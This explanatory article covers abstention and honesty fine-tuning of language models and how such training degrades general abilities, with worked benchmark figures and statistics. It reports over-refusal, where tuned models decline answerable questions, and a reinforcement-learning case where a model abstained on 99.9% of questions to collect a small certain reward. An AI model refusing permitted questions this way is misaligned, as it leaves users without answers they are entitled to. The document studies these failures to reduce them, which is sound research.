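# Preserving General Capabilities During Abstention and Honesty Fine-Tuning

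## Training a model to abstain, and what else it can change

Abstention fine-tuning is the further training of an existing language model to abstain, meaning to say "I don't know" or something similar instead of guessing, when it lacks a reliable answer. A language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and by default it will answer nearly any question. When it has no stored fact to draw on, it often invents a plausible answer, which researchers call a hallucination. The training aims to replace hallucinations with abstentions without changing anything else.

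Training a model to abstain often changes other behavior too. *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) describes some tuned models that abstain too much and others that still hallucinate. The training can also damage abilities it was not meant to affect, such as mathematics, coding and following instructions. Collateral degradation means all of these losses, measured against the model as it was before the new training.

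### Which questions a model should decline

A question is unanswerable if no one could answer it from the information available. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) collects more than 35,000 such questions. One asks how much prednisone to give a dog prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, without stating the dog's weight. Others rest on a false premise or concern something with no agreed answer. An unknown question, by contrast, has an answer that the particular model does not reliably produce. *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, makes the same distinction between "model-agnostic" and "model-specific" unknowns.

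A trainer can therefore write a refusal for the dog question once and reuse it with any model, but must find unknown questions separately for each starting model. A refusal label that suits a small model may be wrong for a large one. *Know Your Limits* (2024), another survey, adds human values as a reason to abstain, so a model may decline a harmful request that it could easily fulfil.

Honesty is a wider aim than abstention. *Alignment for Honesty* (Yang, Chern and colleagues, 2023) defines a model as honest when its output matches what it has learned, and truthful when its output matches the world. If a model's training texts all named Abraham Lincoln as the first American president, it would be honest but wrong to repeat the claim. Honesty in the broad sense also includes not lying and stating confidence at the right level, so honesty fine-tuning might teach a model to begin with "I'm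 about 90% confident" without changing which questions it answers.

### Training by example and training by reward

Supervised fine-tuning works by example. The trainer supplies prompts, each with a target reply, and adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) so that the target becomes more probable. The quantity to drive down is the cross-entropy loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\log P(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})$$

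The *t*s are the tokens of the example, and *P* is the probability the model assigns to each token given the ones before it. A token with probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the sum, and one with probability 0.01 adds about 4.6. In question answering, trainers usually count only the tokens of the reply. The loss doesn't depend on whether the reply is true. If the target is a fact the model never stored, training still pushes the model to state that kind of fact when asked that kind of question, which is one reason ordinary fine-tuning can teach guessing.

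Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards trains a model without a target reply. The model samples several replies to a prompt, and a program or a second model checks each against a reference answer, giving 1 to a correct reply and 0 to anything else. Training then makes the higher-scoring replies more probable. An abstention earns 0, the same as a wrong answer, so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected reward. *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) identifies this as one way that reinforcement learning encourages models to invent missing information. Kirichenko and colleagues observed the effect in Tülu 3, a model series whose developers released a checkpoint after each stage of training. The final stage, which used checkable rewards, lowered the rate at which the model abstained when it should.

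### The R-Tuning recipe

*R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) sets out the procedure that much later work refines. The trainer asks the starting model each question and compares its reply with the reference answer. One of the paper's examples asks where the airline Lion Air has its headquarters. The model answers "Jakarta", which matches the reference, so the question counts as known and keeps "Jakarta" as its target. Another asks for the birthplace of Blaine Willenborg, which is Miami. If the model answers "New York", the question counts as unknown, and the trainer replaces the target "Miami" with a phrase such as "It is not known". Fine-tuning on several thousand questions labelled this way, with the loss above, should teach the model to decline questions like the one about Willenborg.

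Refusal-aware instruction tuning often means replacing the right answer with a refusal. Zhang and colleagues used this replacement only as a variant. Their main method kept the right answer and appended "I am sure" or "I am unsure", because they argued that replacement throws away good labels.

In 2023, the replacement variant raised the refusal rate of LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta, from 2% to 99.5% on questions about things that do not exist. The larger LLaMA-13B went from 24% to 99% on questions with a false premise, such as "Why can mice catch cats?" But every question in those test sets should be refused, so a model that refused everything would score 100%.

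Zhang and colleagues trained on facts from 15 subject domains and tested on answerable questions from those domains and 16 others. In the training domains, the replacement variant of LLaMA-13B answered 44% of questions and got 87% of those right, so it answered about 38% of all questions correctly, compared with 41.5% for the starting model. In the new domains, it answered 30% and got 76% of those right, or 23% of all questions, a third less than the starting model's 34.5%. Wrong answers in the new domains fell much further, from about 65% of questions to 7%, and many users would accept that trade.

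### Estimating knowledge by repeated sampling

A single answer is a crude test of what a model knows, since the same model may answer a question correctly on one try and incorrectly on the next. Yang and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question and called the share that were correct the model's "expected accuracy". They used a very low threshold, counting a question as known if at least one of the ten answers was correct. Their simplest method trains the model to give one of its own correct answers to a known question and a stock apology to an unknown one. Raising the threshold makes the tuned model more reliable but also more likely to abstain.

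Their measures compare the two models question by question. In simplified form the outcomes are these:

| Starting model | Tuned model is correct | Tuned model is wrong | Tuned model declines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Ability kept | Answers worse | Over-refusal |
| Wrong, or declined | New correct answer | Still wrong | Wanted abstention |

The prudence score is the share of the bottom row, excluding new correct answers, that the tuned model declines. The over-conservativeness score is the share of the top row that the model declines. A model that never abstains gets 0 on both.

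Yang and colleagues trained LLaMA2-Chat-13B on 8,000 questions from TriviaQA. On new TriviaQA questions, the simplest method reached a prudence of 48% and an over-conservativeness of 10%, while accuracy fell from 73.7% to 71.3%. A stronger method used all ten sampled replies to each question as training examples, replacing each wrong one with a refusal, so the same question could have conflicting labels. It raised prudence to 68% and over-conservativeness to 16%. On a different question set, over-conservativeness reached 24%. The accuracy figures somewhat favour the tuned models because they count replies that apologise and then give the right answer.

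Outside question answering, the tuning seemed to do little harm. On 1,320 everyday requests, from summaries to emails, GPT-4, acting as judge, rated the starting model 8.62 out of 10 and the two tuned models 8.61 and 8.56. The exception was coding, where scores fell from 6.11 to about 5.7, although scores from a second judge model barely changed.

### Declining, and answering worse

The top row of the table includes two kinds of harm. The tuned model may decline a question that the starting model got right, or it may answer that question incorrectly. Yang and colleagues did not score the second kind separately. They regarded it as forgetting, a matter separate from honesty, and relied on overall accuracy to measure it.

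*DeclineCraft* (2026), a benchmark of questions that come with retrieved documents, includes an unusually clear case of accuracy falling because models declined to answer. It tests two models, of 3 and 7 billion weights, that earlier researchers had tuned to abstain with a method called Trust-Align. On answerable questions, the smaller model fell from 49% correct to 23%, and the larger from 58% to 24.5%. The attempt rate, the share of answerable questions a model answers at all, was only about 43% for both. On the questions they attempted, they were about as accurate as their starting models (52% against 50% for the smaller, and 57% against 60.5% for the larger).

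That steady accuracy is a better sign for the models' ability than for their judgement about when to abstain. A model that declined mainly the questions it would have got wrong should score clearly higher on the questions it still answers. These two models scored barely higher, so either they refused almost regardless of whether they could answer, or they lost some skill and this cancelled the gain from declining selectively.

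A small change in net accuracy can hide a larger loss of correct answers. In *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers*, Zhang (2026) applied plain abstention fine-tuning to a model that answers questions about images. Over 5,626 answerable questions, the tuned model lost 140 correct answers and gained 33 new ones. Net accuracy fell by less than two percentage points, which understates how many users would find that a question the model used to answer correctly no longer works.

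### Why a narrow data set does both

A model uses the same weights for every reply, so a training step that makes "I don't know" more likely after a question about a Bulgarian politician also changes weights that help it write a proof or a line of code.

The overlap may be especially tight for the decision to abstain. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined ten models to find the internal parts that push a model towards answering or abstaining before it produces its first word. In the median model, 5.2% of the parts were responsible, across question sets as different as reading comprehension and open-ended puzzles. If so few parts control the decision, training a model to abstain on trivia should also change its behaviour on algebra. This is an inference, because the study did not train models to abstain. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based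 Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence. It found that declining for lack of knowledge and declining for safety shift a model's internal state in largely the same direction. Training safety refusals first and knowledge refusals afterwards substantially reduced general ability and factual accuracy, while the reverse order preserved both.

Repeating the same refusal adds to the problem. Each factual answer in a data set differs from the others, and the model has to learn when each one applies. The refusal is the same few tokens in thousands of examples, and the quickest way to lower the loss on them is to make those tokens more likely after any prompt. Only the answered examples counteract this, and they do so most strongly for prompts that resemble them, so a data set of trivia has no examples that train the model to keep solving equations.

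Reinforcement learning can also teach a model to abstain on nearly everything. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer questions by searching Wikipedia over several steps. With no reward for abstaining, it was right about half the time. When abstaining earned a reward of 0.05, against 1 for a correct answer, it abstained on 99.9% of questions. Answering would have earned far more reward on average, but abstaining takes one step and searching takes many, so the model discovered the small, certain reward first. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) reports a similar collapse into constant abstention.

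Fine-tuning can make a model's answers less accurate even when it doesn't teach the model to abstain. Yang and colleagues also fine-tuned their model on the same 8,000 questions using the correct answer as the target for every question. Its accuracy fell to 87.7% on a set of easy questions that the starting model always got right. Their abstention-trained models stayed near 96%, so on this test, teaching refusals reduced accuracy less than training the model to give answers it did not know.

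Adding a small number of examples can also make a model refuse too often. Yang and colleagues added 284 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across 57 subjects, to the 8,000 trivia questions, making up less than 4% of the total. With their ten-reply method, over-refusal on MMLU rose from 4% to 45%, and accuracy fell from 50% to 34%. The same 284 questions did little harm under a milder labelling method.

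An and Xu (2025), in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, retested R-Tuning on newer models, training on a single set of simple relational facts. Llama3-8B-Instruct's score fell from 48.8% to 40.5% on questions of that type, and from 68.4% to 26.3% on TriviaQA, which was not in the training data. Their published scores imply that about 35 of the 42 points lost on TriviaQA came from questions the model now declined, counting answers marked "unsure", and about 7 from questions it now got wrong, assuming it gained no new correct answers. The original R-Tuning work had called refusal a "meta-skill" that carries over to new tasks. Refusal did carry over here, but the ability to judge when to refuse seems to generalise less well. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) likewise notes that abstention learned through instruction tuning struggles to generalise across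 domains.

### What the trainer can set

A trainer who wants the abstentions without the losses has these choices to make:

- the share of training examples that call for an abstention (Yang and colleagues drew on an even split of questions the model got right and wrong; the basic R-Tuning recipe takes whatever split the starting model produces);
- which questions get a refusal label, and what to do when similar questions get opposite ones;
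- how much ordinary instruction data, or data of the kind used in earlier training, to mix in;
- whether to add a KL penalty, a term in the loss that grows as the model's output probabilities drift from those of the starting model;
- which weights may move: all of them, a small trainable correction such as LoRA (low-rank adaptation), or none;
- the learning rate, the length of training and the weight of each token in the loss (R-Tuning used a learning rate twenty times that of Yang and colleagues);
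- in reinforcement learning, what a correct answer, a wrong answer and an abstention each earn.

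## Measuring the loss of general ability

A single accuracy score before and after fine-tuning is a poor measure of how much general ability a model loses under each of these choices. The score does not separate refusals from wrong answers, and it can change because the tester used a different prompt or because repeated runs of the same training produced different models. A fair test gives the original and fine-tuned models the same prompts, counts refusals separately from wrong answers, repeats the training several times, and includes subjects that the new training data did not cover.

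### Splitting accuracy in two

When a declined question scores zero, accuracy is the product of two quantities:

$$\text{accuracy} = \text{attempt rate} \times \text{accuracy on attempted questions}$$

A model that attempts 80% of questions and gets 75% of those right scores 60% overall, the same as a model that attempts every question and gets 60% right. The first model abstains on 20% of questions and answers 20% wrongly, while the second answers 40% wrongly.

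*DeclineCraft* reports both factors for the two Trust-Align models described earlier and for a third tuned model, Abstain-R1. Its 1,000 questions are about the video game Minecraft. The answers to 700 of them appear in wiki pages dated up to 31 March 2025. The other 300 are about things added to the wiki only later, such as how much protection copper horse armor gives. Each model receives five passages retrieved from the older pages and may also use its own knowledge. Three judge models score each answer to an answerable question 1, 0.5 or 0, and a refusal scores 0.

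| Model | Unanswerable questions declined | Answerable questions attempted | Accuracy on attempted questions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct (starting model) | 35.7% | 98%* | 50.3% | 49.1% |
| Trust-Align 3B | 89.3% | 43.6% | 52.2% | 22.7% |
| Abstain-R1 3B, with its own prompt | 87.7% | 73.1% | 61%* | 44.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (starting model) | 57.0% | 96%* | 60.5% | 57.9% |
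| Trust-Align 7B | 89.7% | 42.7% | 57.4% | 24.5% |

The starred figures follow from the identity. For Trust-Align 3B, the identity gives 0.436 × 0.522, or 22.8%, which matches the published 22.7% apart from rounding. For the 7B model, it gives 0.427 × 0.574, or 24.5%.

The fourth column makes the Trust-Align models look almost undamaged apart from their refusals. This slightly understates the loss, because the starting model's 50.3% covers nearly every question and Trust-Align 3B's 52.2% covers only the questions it answered. On the 395 answerable questions that Trust-Align 3B declined, its starting model scored 43.2%. The starting model must therefore have scored about 57% on the other 305, where Trust-Align 3B scored 52%. Refusals account for 24.4 of the 26.4 points lost, and worse answers for the remaining 2.0. The same calculation for the 7B model gives 30.0 points from refusals and 3.4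 from worse answers, so refusals account for about 90% of the loss in both models.

Those refusals were only weakly concentrated on hard questions. The starting model did worse on the declined questions than on the rest, but the 40 other configurations in the benchmark averaged 65.7% on them, compared with 68.5% on all answerable questions.

Trust-Align's training rule explains some of this. It teaches a model to abstain whenever the retrieved documents do not state the answer, whereas *DeclineCraft* also accepts answers from memory. But the retriever found the passage behind the question 91% of the time, so missing passages account for only roughly 63 of the 3B model's 395 refusals, perhaps more if some answers had to be inferred from the passage.

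### The effect of the prompt

Abstain-R1 is a 3-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning to say "I don't know" and state what information is missing. Its developers trained it with one particular prompt template, so *DeclineCraft* tested it with that template. *DeclineCraft* also tested the starting model, which had no abstention training, with the same template. The starting model declined 75.7% of unanswerable questions, up from 35.7% with the benchmark's ordinary prompt, and attempted 75.9% of answerable ones.

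The template alone accounts for 40 of the 52 points by which Abstain-R1 exceeds its starting model in correct refusals, and training accounts for the other 12. The template also accounts for about 22 of the 25 points lost in attempt rate, leaving about 3 for training. Comparing the tuned model under its new template with the starting model under the old one would overstate the effect of training on correct refusals about fourfold.

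Prompts can have an even larger effect. *DeclineCraft* also tested six untuned models with an instruction to answer only from the supplied passage. The models declined between 33% and 78% of answerable questions, depending on the model and its settings, compared with 5% to 19% under the ordinary prompt. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) reports that ordinary instruction tuning can raise both accuracy and needless abstention, so a rising total score does not rule out over-refusal. The safest design tests both models under both templates, which takes four runs instead of the usual two.

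### Along the trade-off or beyond it

*DeclineCraft* concludes that fine-tuning for abstention moves models along the trade-off between declining and attempting questions without improving it. The trade-off line comes from the 40 other configurations, which cover 27 models, some tested both with and without a reasoning step. For each attempt rate, the line shows the highest share of unanswerable questions declined by any configuration that attempts at least that share of answerable ones. Abstain-R1 is on or near the line but not above it, because Gemini 2.5 Flash declines the same share of unanswerable questions (87.7%) and attempts more of the answerable ones (78.7%). Trust-Align declines more than 87.7%, but the difference is smaller than its uncertainty, and it attempts far fewer questions than any other configuration.

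The conclusion is fair for someone choosing among available models. It is less secure as a judgment of the training, because the line comes from other models, many of them much larger. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct started far below the line. A Gemma 4 model with a similar attempt rate declined 73.7% of unanswerable questions, twice as many as Qwen did.

A rough way to judge the training is to add the share of unanswerable questions a model declines to the share of answerable ones it attempts. A model that refuses at random scores 100. Trust-Align 3B scores 133, the same as its starting model, so each percentage point it gained in declining unanswerable questions came with a point lost in attempting answerable ones. The 7B version fell from about 153 to 132. Abstain-R1 scores 161, compared with 152 for its starting model using the same template, which looks like a modest gain in telling the two kinds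 of question apart. Both rates can also rise together, as they did in 33 of the 40 configurations when retrieved passages were supplied.

These results come from three small models answering questions about one game. Neither method was trained for that task, since Trust-Align used a different rule and Abstain-R1 had no retrieved passages during training. The results therefore show how the methods transfer to a new task, but give little evidence of how they perform in their intended setting.

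### Tests outside the training domain

A score on Minecraft questions doesn't measure whether a model can still write working code, so trainers use general benchmarks: GSM8K for grade-school mathematics, HumanEval for short Python programs, MMLU for general knowledge and IFEval for instruction following. IFEval uses instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum length, so it needs no judge model.

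*Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) reports IFEval scores after abstention training, which rewarded models for answering from a supplied text when it was sufficient and declining when it was not. The scores were generally comparable with those of the starting models, or better. This is useful evidence, but IFEval tests only instruction following, and its prompts rarely give a model a reason to decline.

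Multiple-choice scores alone can make abstention look like a loss of ability. Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, points out that a random guess on a four-choice MMLU question earns 0.25 on average, while an abstention earns 0. If a model guesses randomly on the 20% of questions it knows nothing about, and training teaches it to abstain on them instead, its expected score falls by five percentage points (20% of 0.25) even though it has lost no knowledge.

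Penalising wrong answers removes the incentive to guess, but the resulting score no longer measures ability. Ravikumar rescored 2024 results on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, by subtracting the percentage wrong from the percentage right. GPT-4o got 38.2% right and 60.8% wrong, for a score of −22.6. Claude 3 Haiku got 5.1% right, got 19.6% wrong and declined the rest, for a score of −14.5. Haiku ranks higher even though it was right on only 21% of the questions it attempted, compared with 39% for GPT-4o. To see whether training has damaged a model, testers need the correct, wrong and declined shares separately.

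### How large a difference has to be

The questions in a test are a sample, and a different sample would give a slightly different score. For a test that marks each answer right or wrong, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error, which is the typical size of that variation:

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The standard error of a model's score is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the score and *n* is the number of questions. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. For a model that scores 80%, the standard error is 6.3 percentage points on 40 questions, 1.7 on 541 questions (the size of IFEval), and 1.1 on 1,300 questions (roughly the size of GSM8K's test set). At a score of 50%, each standard error is a quarter larger.

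A comparison involves two scores, and both are uncertain. A tester who knows only the two totals has to multiply the standard error by √2. A tester who has both models' results question by question can do better, because a hard question is usually hard for both. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the standard error of such a paired difference is usually close to that of one model's score alone. The smallest differences that pass the usual 5% significance test, for models scoring around 80%, are then:

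| Questions | Standard error of one score | Difference needed, totals only | Difference needed, paired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6.3 points | 17.5 points | 12.4 points |
| 541 | 1.7 points | 4.8 points | 3.4 points |
| 1,300 | 1.1 points | 3.1 points | 2.2 points |

On a 40-question test, one answer is worth 2.5 points, so neither a two-point nor a five-point fall can be distinguished from noise. On IFEval, a two-point fall is within the noise, but a five-point fall is just statistically significant, even when only total scores are compared. On GSM8K, a three-point fall is convincing only when results are paired by question, and a two-point fall is marginal even then.

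IFEval scores that look "comparable" are still compatible with a real loss of two or three points. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026), which studies a small model edit and involves no abstention training, reports score changes from −3.4 to +4.0 points on tests of 500 questions each. Every confidence interval included zero, and the paper describes the result as no measurable shift with limited precision.

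The same check on the Trust-Align figures gives reasonable evidence that training made the 7B model's answers worse, beyond the refusals, but weak evidence for the 3B model. The 7B model's deficit of about 8 points on the 299 questions it attempted is larger than the 5.5 that a paired test would need. The 3B model's deficit of about 4.5 points on 305 questions is smaller than the 5.6 or so it would need.

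Paired results can also make a small change convincing. The accuracy of Zhang's image-question model, described earlier, fell by a net 1.9 points. The tuned and starting models differed in correctness on only 173 of the 5,626 questions, so the standard error of that fall is about 0.23 points, and chance is a very unlikely explanation.

The variation between attempts, described earlier, can also look like damage. An and Xu sort test questions by whether the starting model answers them correctly, then check whether the tuned model still gets the correct ones right. If the starting model has a 70% chance of answering a question correctly, it will get it right on one try and wrong on the next 21% of the time, even without training. Running the starting model twice shows how many such "losses" occur by chance. Averaging several answers per question also reduces this variation. Wang estimates that,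 on HumanEval's 164 problems, comparing total scores can detect an 11-point difference at a score of 50%, while comparing paired, averaged results can detect a difference of 2 to 4 points.

The formula assumes that the questions are independent, but in reading tests, several questions often share a passage. Miller found that correcting for this tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading-comprehension test, from 0.44 to 1.34.

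### Repeating the training

A larger test does not reduce the variation between training runs. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) three times fine-tuned a model to reason in Greek, changing only the random seed, which sets the order of the data and the initial values of the new weights. The three models scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on the same questions. The lowest-scoring model missed the requested answer format on 41% of questions, against 10% and 3% for the others. A tester who saw only that run would have reported a serious loss of instruction following and attributed it to the training recipe.

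Their standard deviation between runs was 4.4 points. From that, they calculated that detecting a 6.3-point effect would take about 11 runs of each recipe, and a 3.2-point effect about 40, more than they could run. This standard deviation is a rough estimate because it comes from three runs, and results may vary by a larger or smaller amount in abstention training.

*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) describes a more extreme case, again from fine-tuning for other purposes, in which Llama-2 was trained on data with 40% of the labels flipped. One seed gave no loss, another an 11% loss and a third a complete collapse. Single runs may be most misleading in such extreme settings, since a small difference at the start can decide whether the model collapses. A published gap of a few points between two abstention recipes, each trained once, is weak evidence about either.

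### AbstentionBench

AbstentionBench, the source of the prednisone question in the first section, tests abstention far more broadly than DeclineCraft does. Kirichenko and colleagues chose 17 datasets from a shortlist of 82 and made three more by deleting the background from problems in GSM8K, MMLU's mathematics subjects and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The benchmark covers missing facts, false premises and questions with no agreed answer, as well as matters of opinion, unclear requests and events after the model's training.

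The benchmark measures recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains; precision, the share of its abstentions that were warranted; and accuracy on the questions that have answers. Most untuned models had precision near 1, so they rarely abstained without cause.

Precision is an unreliable measure of over-refusal, however, because it depends on the mix of questions. Suppose a model declines 90% of unanswerable questions and 30% of answerable ones. Its precision is 75% if the test has equal numbers of each, and 96% if nine in ten questions are unanswerable. Its attempt rate on answerable questions is 70% in both cases, so the attempt rate is better for comparing the model before and after training.

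AbstentionBench is well suited to showing whether training for something else has damaged abstention. The model s1.1, a version of Qwen2.5 32B with further training in step-by-step reasoning, was more accurate than the original (80% against 75%), but its abstention recall was lower (43% against 71%). A trainer who measured only accuracy would have missed this loss.

AbstentionBench is much less informative about general abilities. Its accuracy figure averages over reading comprehension, mathematics, science and factual questions. It includes no coding or instruction-following test, so a good score after abstention training doesn't show that the model can still program. The answerable questions also come from the same datasets as the unanswerable ones, so the test sometimes falls within the training domain. Kirichenko and colleagues note that the training portion of one of their datasets,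 CoCoNot, was in the training data of the Tülu models they tested.

Scores also depend on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that judges whether each reply is an abstention. It agreed with human labels 88% of the time. Changing the judge or its instructions between the two tests could create a difference in scores by itself. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found in two applications that ignoring such choices made standard errors 53% to 70% too small.

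Abstention scores depend as much on how abstention is defined as on the judge. AbstentionBench accepts "Leopards don't have wings" as an abstention when a question assumes that they do. *DeclineCraft* counts an unsupported denial that something exists as a failure to abstain, since the thing may be newer than the model's information. Under this stricter rule, with retrieved passages, Command A declined 69.7% of unanswerable questions and the Qwen3.5 models 35.1%. Counting denials as abstentions would raise these rates to 72.0% and 73.9%. Training that only taught a model to deny what it does not recognise could therefore look like a large gain on AbstentionBench and no gain on *DeclineCraft*.

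## The share of unanswerable questions in the training data

The unanswerable share is the percentage of training examples whose target or rewarded response is an abstention. A model trained on a mix of answerable and unanswerable questions learns both when to abstain and how often. Raising the share gives the model more practice at recognizing questions it should not answer, but it also makes the model more inclined to abstain in general, including on questions it could have answered.

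### How the share changes a decision

Bayes' rule gives the size of this effect in an idealised case. Suppose a question contains a clue that occurs four times as often in answerable questions as in unanswerable ones. The odds that the question is unanswerable are then

$$\frac{P(\text{unanswerable}\mid\text{clue})}{P(\text{answerable}\mid\text{clue})}=\frac{s}{1-s}\times\frac{1}{4}$$

where *s* is the unanswerable share. If half of the training data is unanswerable, the odds start at 1 to 1 and the clue moves them to 1 to 4, a 20% chance. If 5% of the data is unanswerable, they start at 1 to 19 and end at 1 to 76, a chance of about 1.3%. The clue is equally strong in both cases, yet the probability differs by a factor of 15.

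Supervised fine-tuning pushes a model towards these probabilities, because the cross-entropy loss is lowest when the probability of each reply matches its frequency after similar prompts. A 20% chance of refusal can be enough to make a model refuse, because refusals all begin with the same words while the remaining probability is split among different answers. If a model gives "I don't know" a probability of 20% and spreads the other 80% evenly over ten answers, at 8% each, the refusal is the most likely reply. At 1.3%, the refusal is the least likely. Over-refusal should therefore appear first on questions where the model spreads probability over several answers.

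Reinforcement learning has a similar threshold. Suppose the model gets a reward of 1 for correctly answering an answerable question or abstaining on an unanswerable one, and 0 otherwise. Let *u* be the chance that the question is unanswerable and *p* the chance that the model would get it right if it has an answer. The average reward is *u* for abstaining and (1 − *u*)*p* for answering, so abstaining is better when *p* is below *u*/(1 − *u*). In the example, a model trained on the even mix should abstain whenever its chance of success is below 25%. With a 5% share, it should abstain only below 1.3%. A high share therefore does the most harm on hard problems.

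The calculation assumes that the model detects the clue equally well at every share, but training can also make it better at telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones. That ability depends on which unanswerable examples the trainer uses as well as how many. In *Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers to predict, from a language model's internal state, whether a passage answers a question. One version learned from unanswerable questions with their original passages, which were on topic but lacked the answer. Another learned from the same questions with the passages deleted. The researchers then set the cut-offs for both versions using the same labelled examples. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on SQuAD 2.0, a reading test, the version trained with passages ranked a random answerable question above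 a random unanswerable one 94.7% of the time, against 92.3% for the other. Moving the cut-off cannot close that gap because it doesn't change how the questions are ranked. The study did not fine-tune the language models, so its result applies to abstention training only by analogy.

### Unanswerable mathematics problems

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, varied the share directly in reinforcement learning on mathematics. They began with DeepScaleR, a set of 40,307 competition problems with known answers, and set aside 300 for evaluation. OpenAI's o3-mini then made problems unanswerable by deleting a necessary fact, making one vague, adding a condition that conflicts with reality, asking about something the problem never mentions, or removing the question.

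In one example, someone writes consecutive positive integers starting with 1 on a blackboard and erases one of them. The remaining numbers average 35 7/17, so the erased number must be 7. Without the words "starting with 1", the erased number could also be 37, if the integers ran from 27 to 44. A model trained only on solvable problems assumed, with no basis, that there were 18 integers and answered 37.

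Two of the researchers checked a sample of 300 rewritten problems and judged 87% of them correct, though their agreement was only moderate. If any of the other 13% still had solutions, the model would be rewarded for refusing them, and the number of such errors grows with the share of unanswerable questions. In *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026), a teacher model prompted to abstain where appropriate still gave a confident, specific answer to 21% of 36,480 supposedly unanswerable problems. Some of those answers were probably hallucinations, but others may have been right.

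Shi and colleagues replaced 0%, 1%, 10%, 30% or 50% of the training problems with unanswerable ones. Because the total stayed the same, a model trained at 50% practised on half as many solvable problems as one trained at 0%. The comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of excessive caution from the effect of less practice at mathematics. Every training prompt included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model did not know the answer. The reward, the same as in the calculation above, included no extra penalty for a needless refusal.

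Two of the four models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, had no instruction tuning, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did. Training with no unanswerable problems removed much of the models' initial abstention. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, refused 30% of the human-written unanswerable problems in the UMWP test before training and 8% after. Kirichenko and colleagues saw the same kind of loss in Tülu 3.

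The next table compares a 0% share with a 10% share. Each cell gives the score at 0% and then at 10%.

| Test | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Unanswerable questions refused (%)** | | | | |
| UMWP | 1 → 81 | 8 → 85 | 0 → 4 | 0 → 79 |
| SelfAware (factual) | 1 → 94 | 9 → 99 | 16 → 35 | 1 → 70 |
| Rewritten problems | 1 → 73 | 2 → 90 | 0 → 1 | 0 → 75 |
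| **Accuracy on answerable questions (%)** | | | | |
| GSM8K | 90 → 88 | 90 → 85 | 80 → 80 | 83 → 79 |
| MATH-500 | 70 → 70 | 72 → 72 | 70 → 70 | 43 → 40 |
| Olympiad problems | 25 → 23 | 25 → 23 | 23 → 22 | 11 → 9 |
| Minerva | 24 → 22 | 23 → 19 | 17 → 17 | 17 → 19 |
| AMC 2023 | 55 → 47 | 57 → 50 | 57 → 47 | 15 → 12 |
| Average change in accuracy (points) | −2.8 | −3.6 | −2.2 | −2.0 |

The averages are calculated from the scores rather than the published differences, because two of those differences are wrong. The paper gives Llama's change on GSM8K as −1 point when it is −4, and the smallest model's gain on SelfAware as 15 points when it is 19.

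Accuracy fell in 14 of the 20 comparisons, stayed the same in five and rose in one. Most of the drops are too small individually to distinguish from chance. The clearest drops are on GSM8K, where the two instruction-tuned models lost 5 and 4 points. The biggest are on AMC 2023, but that test has only 40 questions. Because accuracy fell in most comparisons, the results suggest a real loss of two to four points. The table gives a single score for each recipe, so the variation between training runs is unknown.

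This drop in mathematical performance is relative to a model given the same reinforcement learning without unanswerable problems, not to the starting model, which might well have been worse at mathematics than either trained model.

The refusal figures outside mathematics are harder to interpret. SelfAware contains only unanswerable questions, such as where all aliens are located, so it cannot detect over-refusal. Shi and colleagues conclude that the models learned to recognise the limits of their own knowledge. But all five answerable tests were in mathematics, so the results don't show whether a model that refused 99% of SelfAware would still name the capital of France. The study also didn't test coding or instruction following.

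### Raising the share further

The smallest model barely learned to refuse mathematics problems at a 10% share. Averaged over the three unanswerable tests, its refusal rate was about 15% at shares of 0%, 1% and 10%, then about 90% at 30% and 95% at 50%. This is probably because reinforcement learning can reward only the replies a model produces. If a model says "I don't know" to one unanswerable problem in a hundred, at a 10% share it is rewarded for abstaining about once in a thousand replies, and the signal from other replies may outweigh that reward. Qwen2.5-7B needed a smaller share, refusing about 80% at 10% and 95% at 30%. A 1% share, or about 400 problems, had little effect on any of the models.

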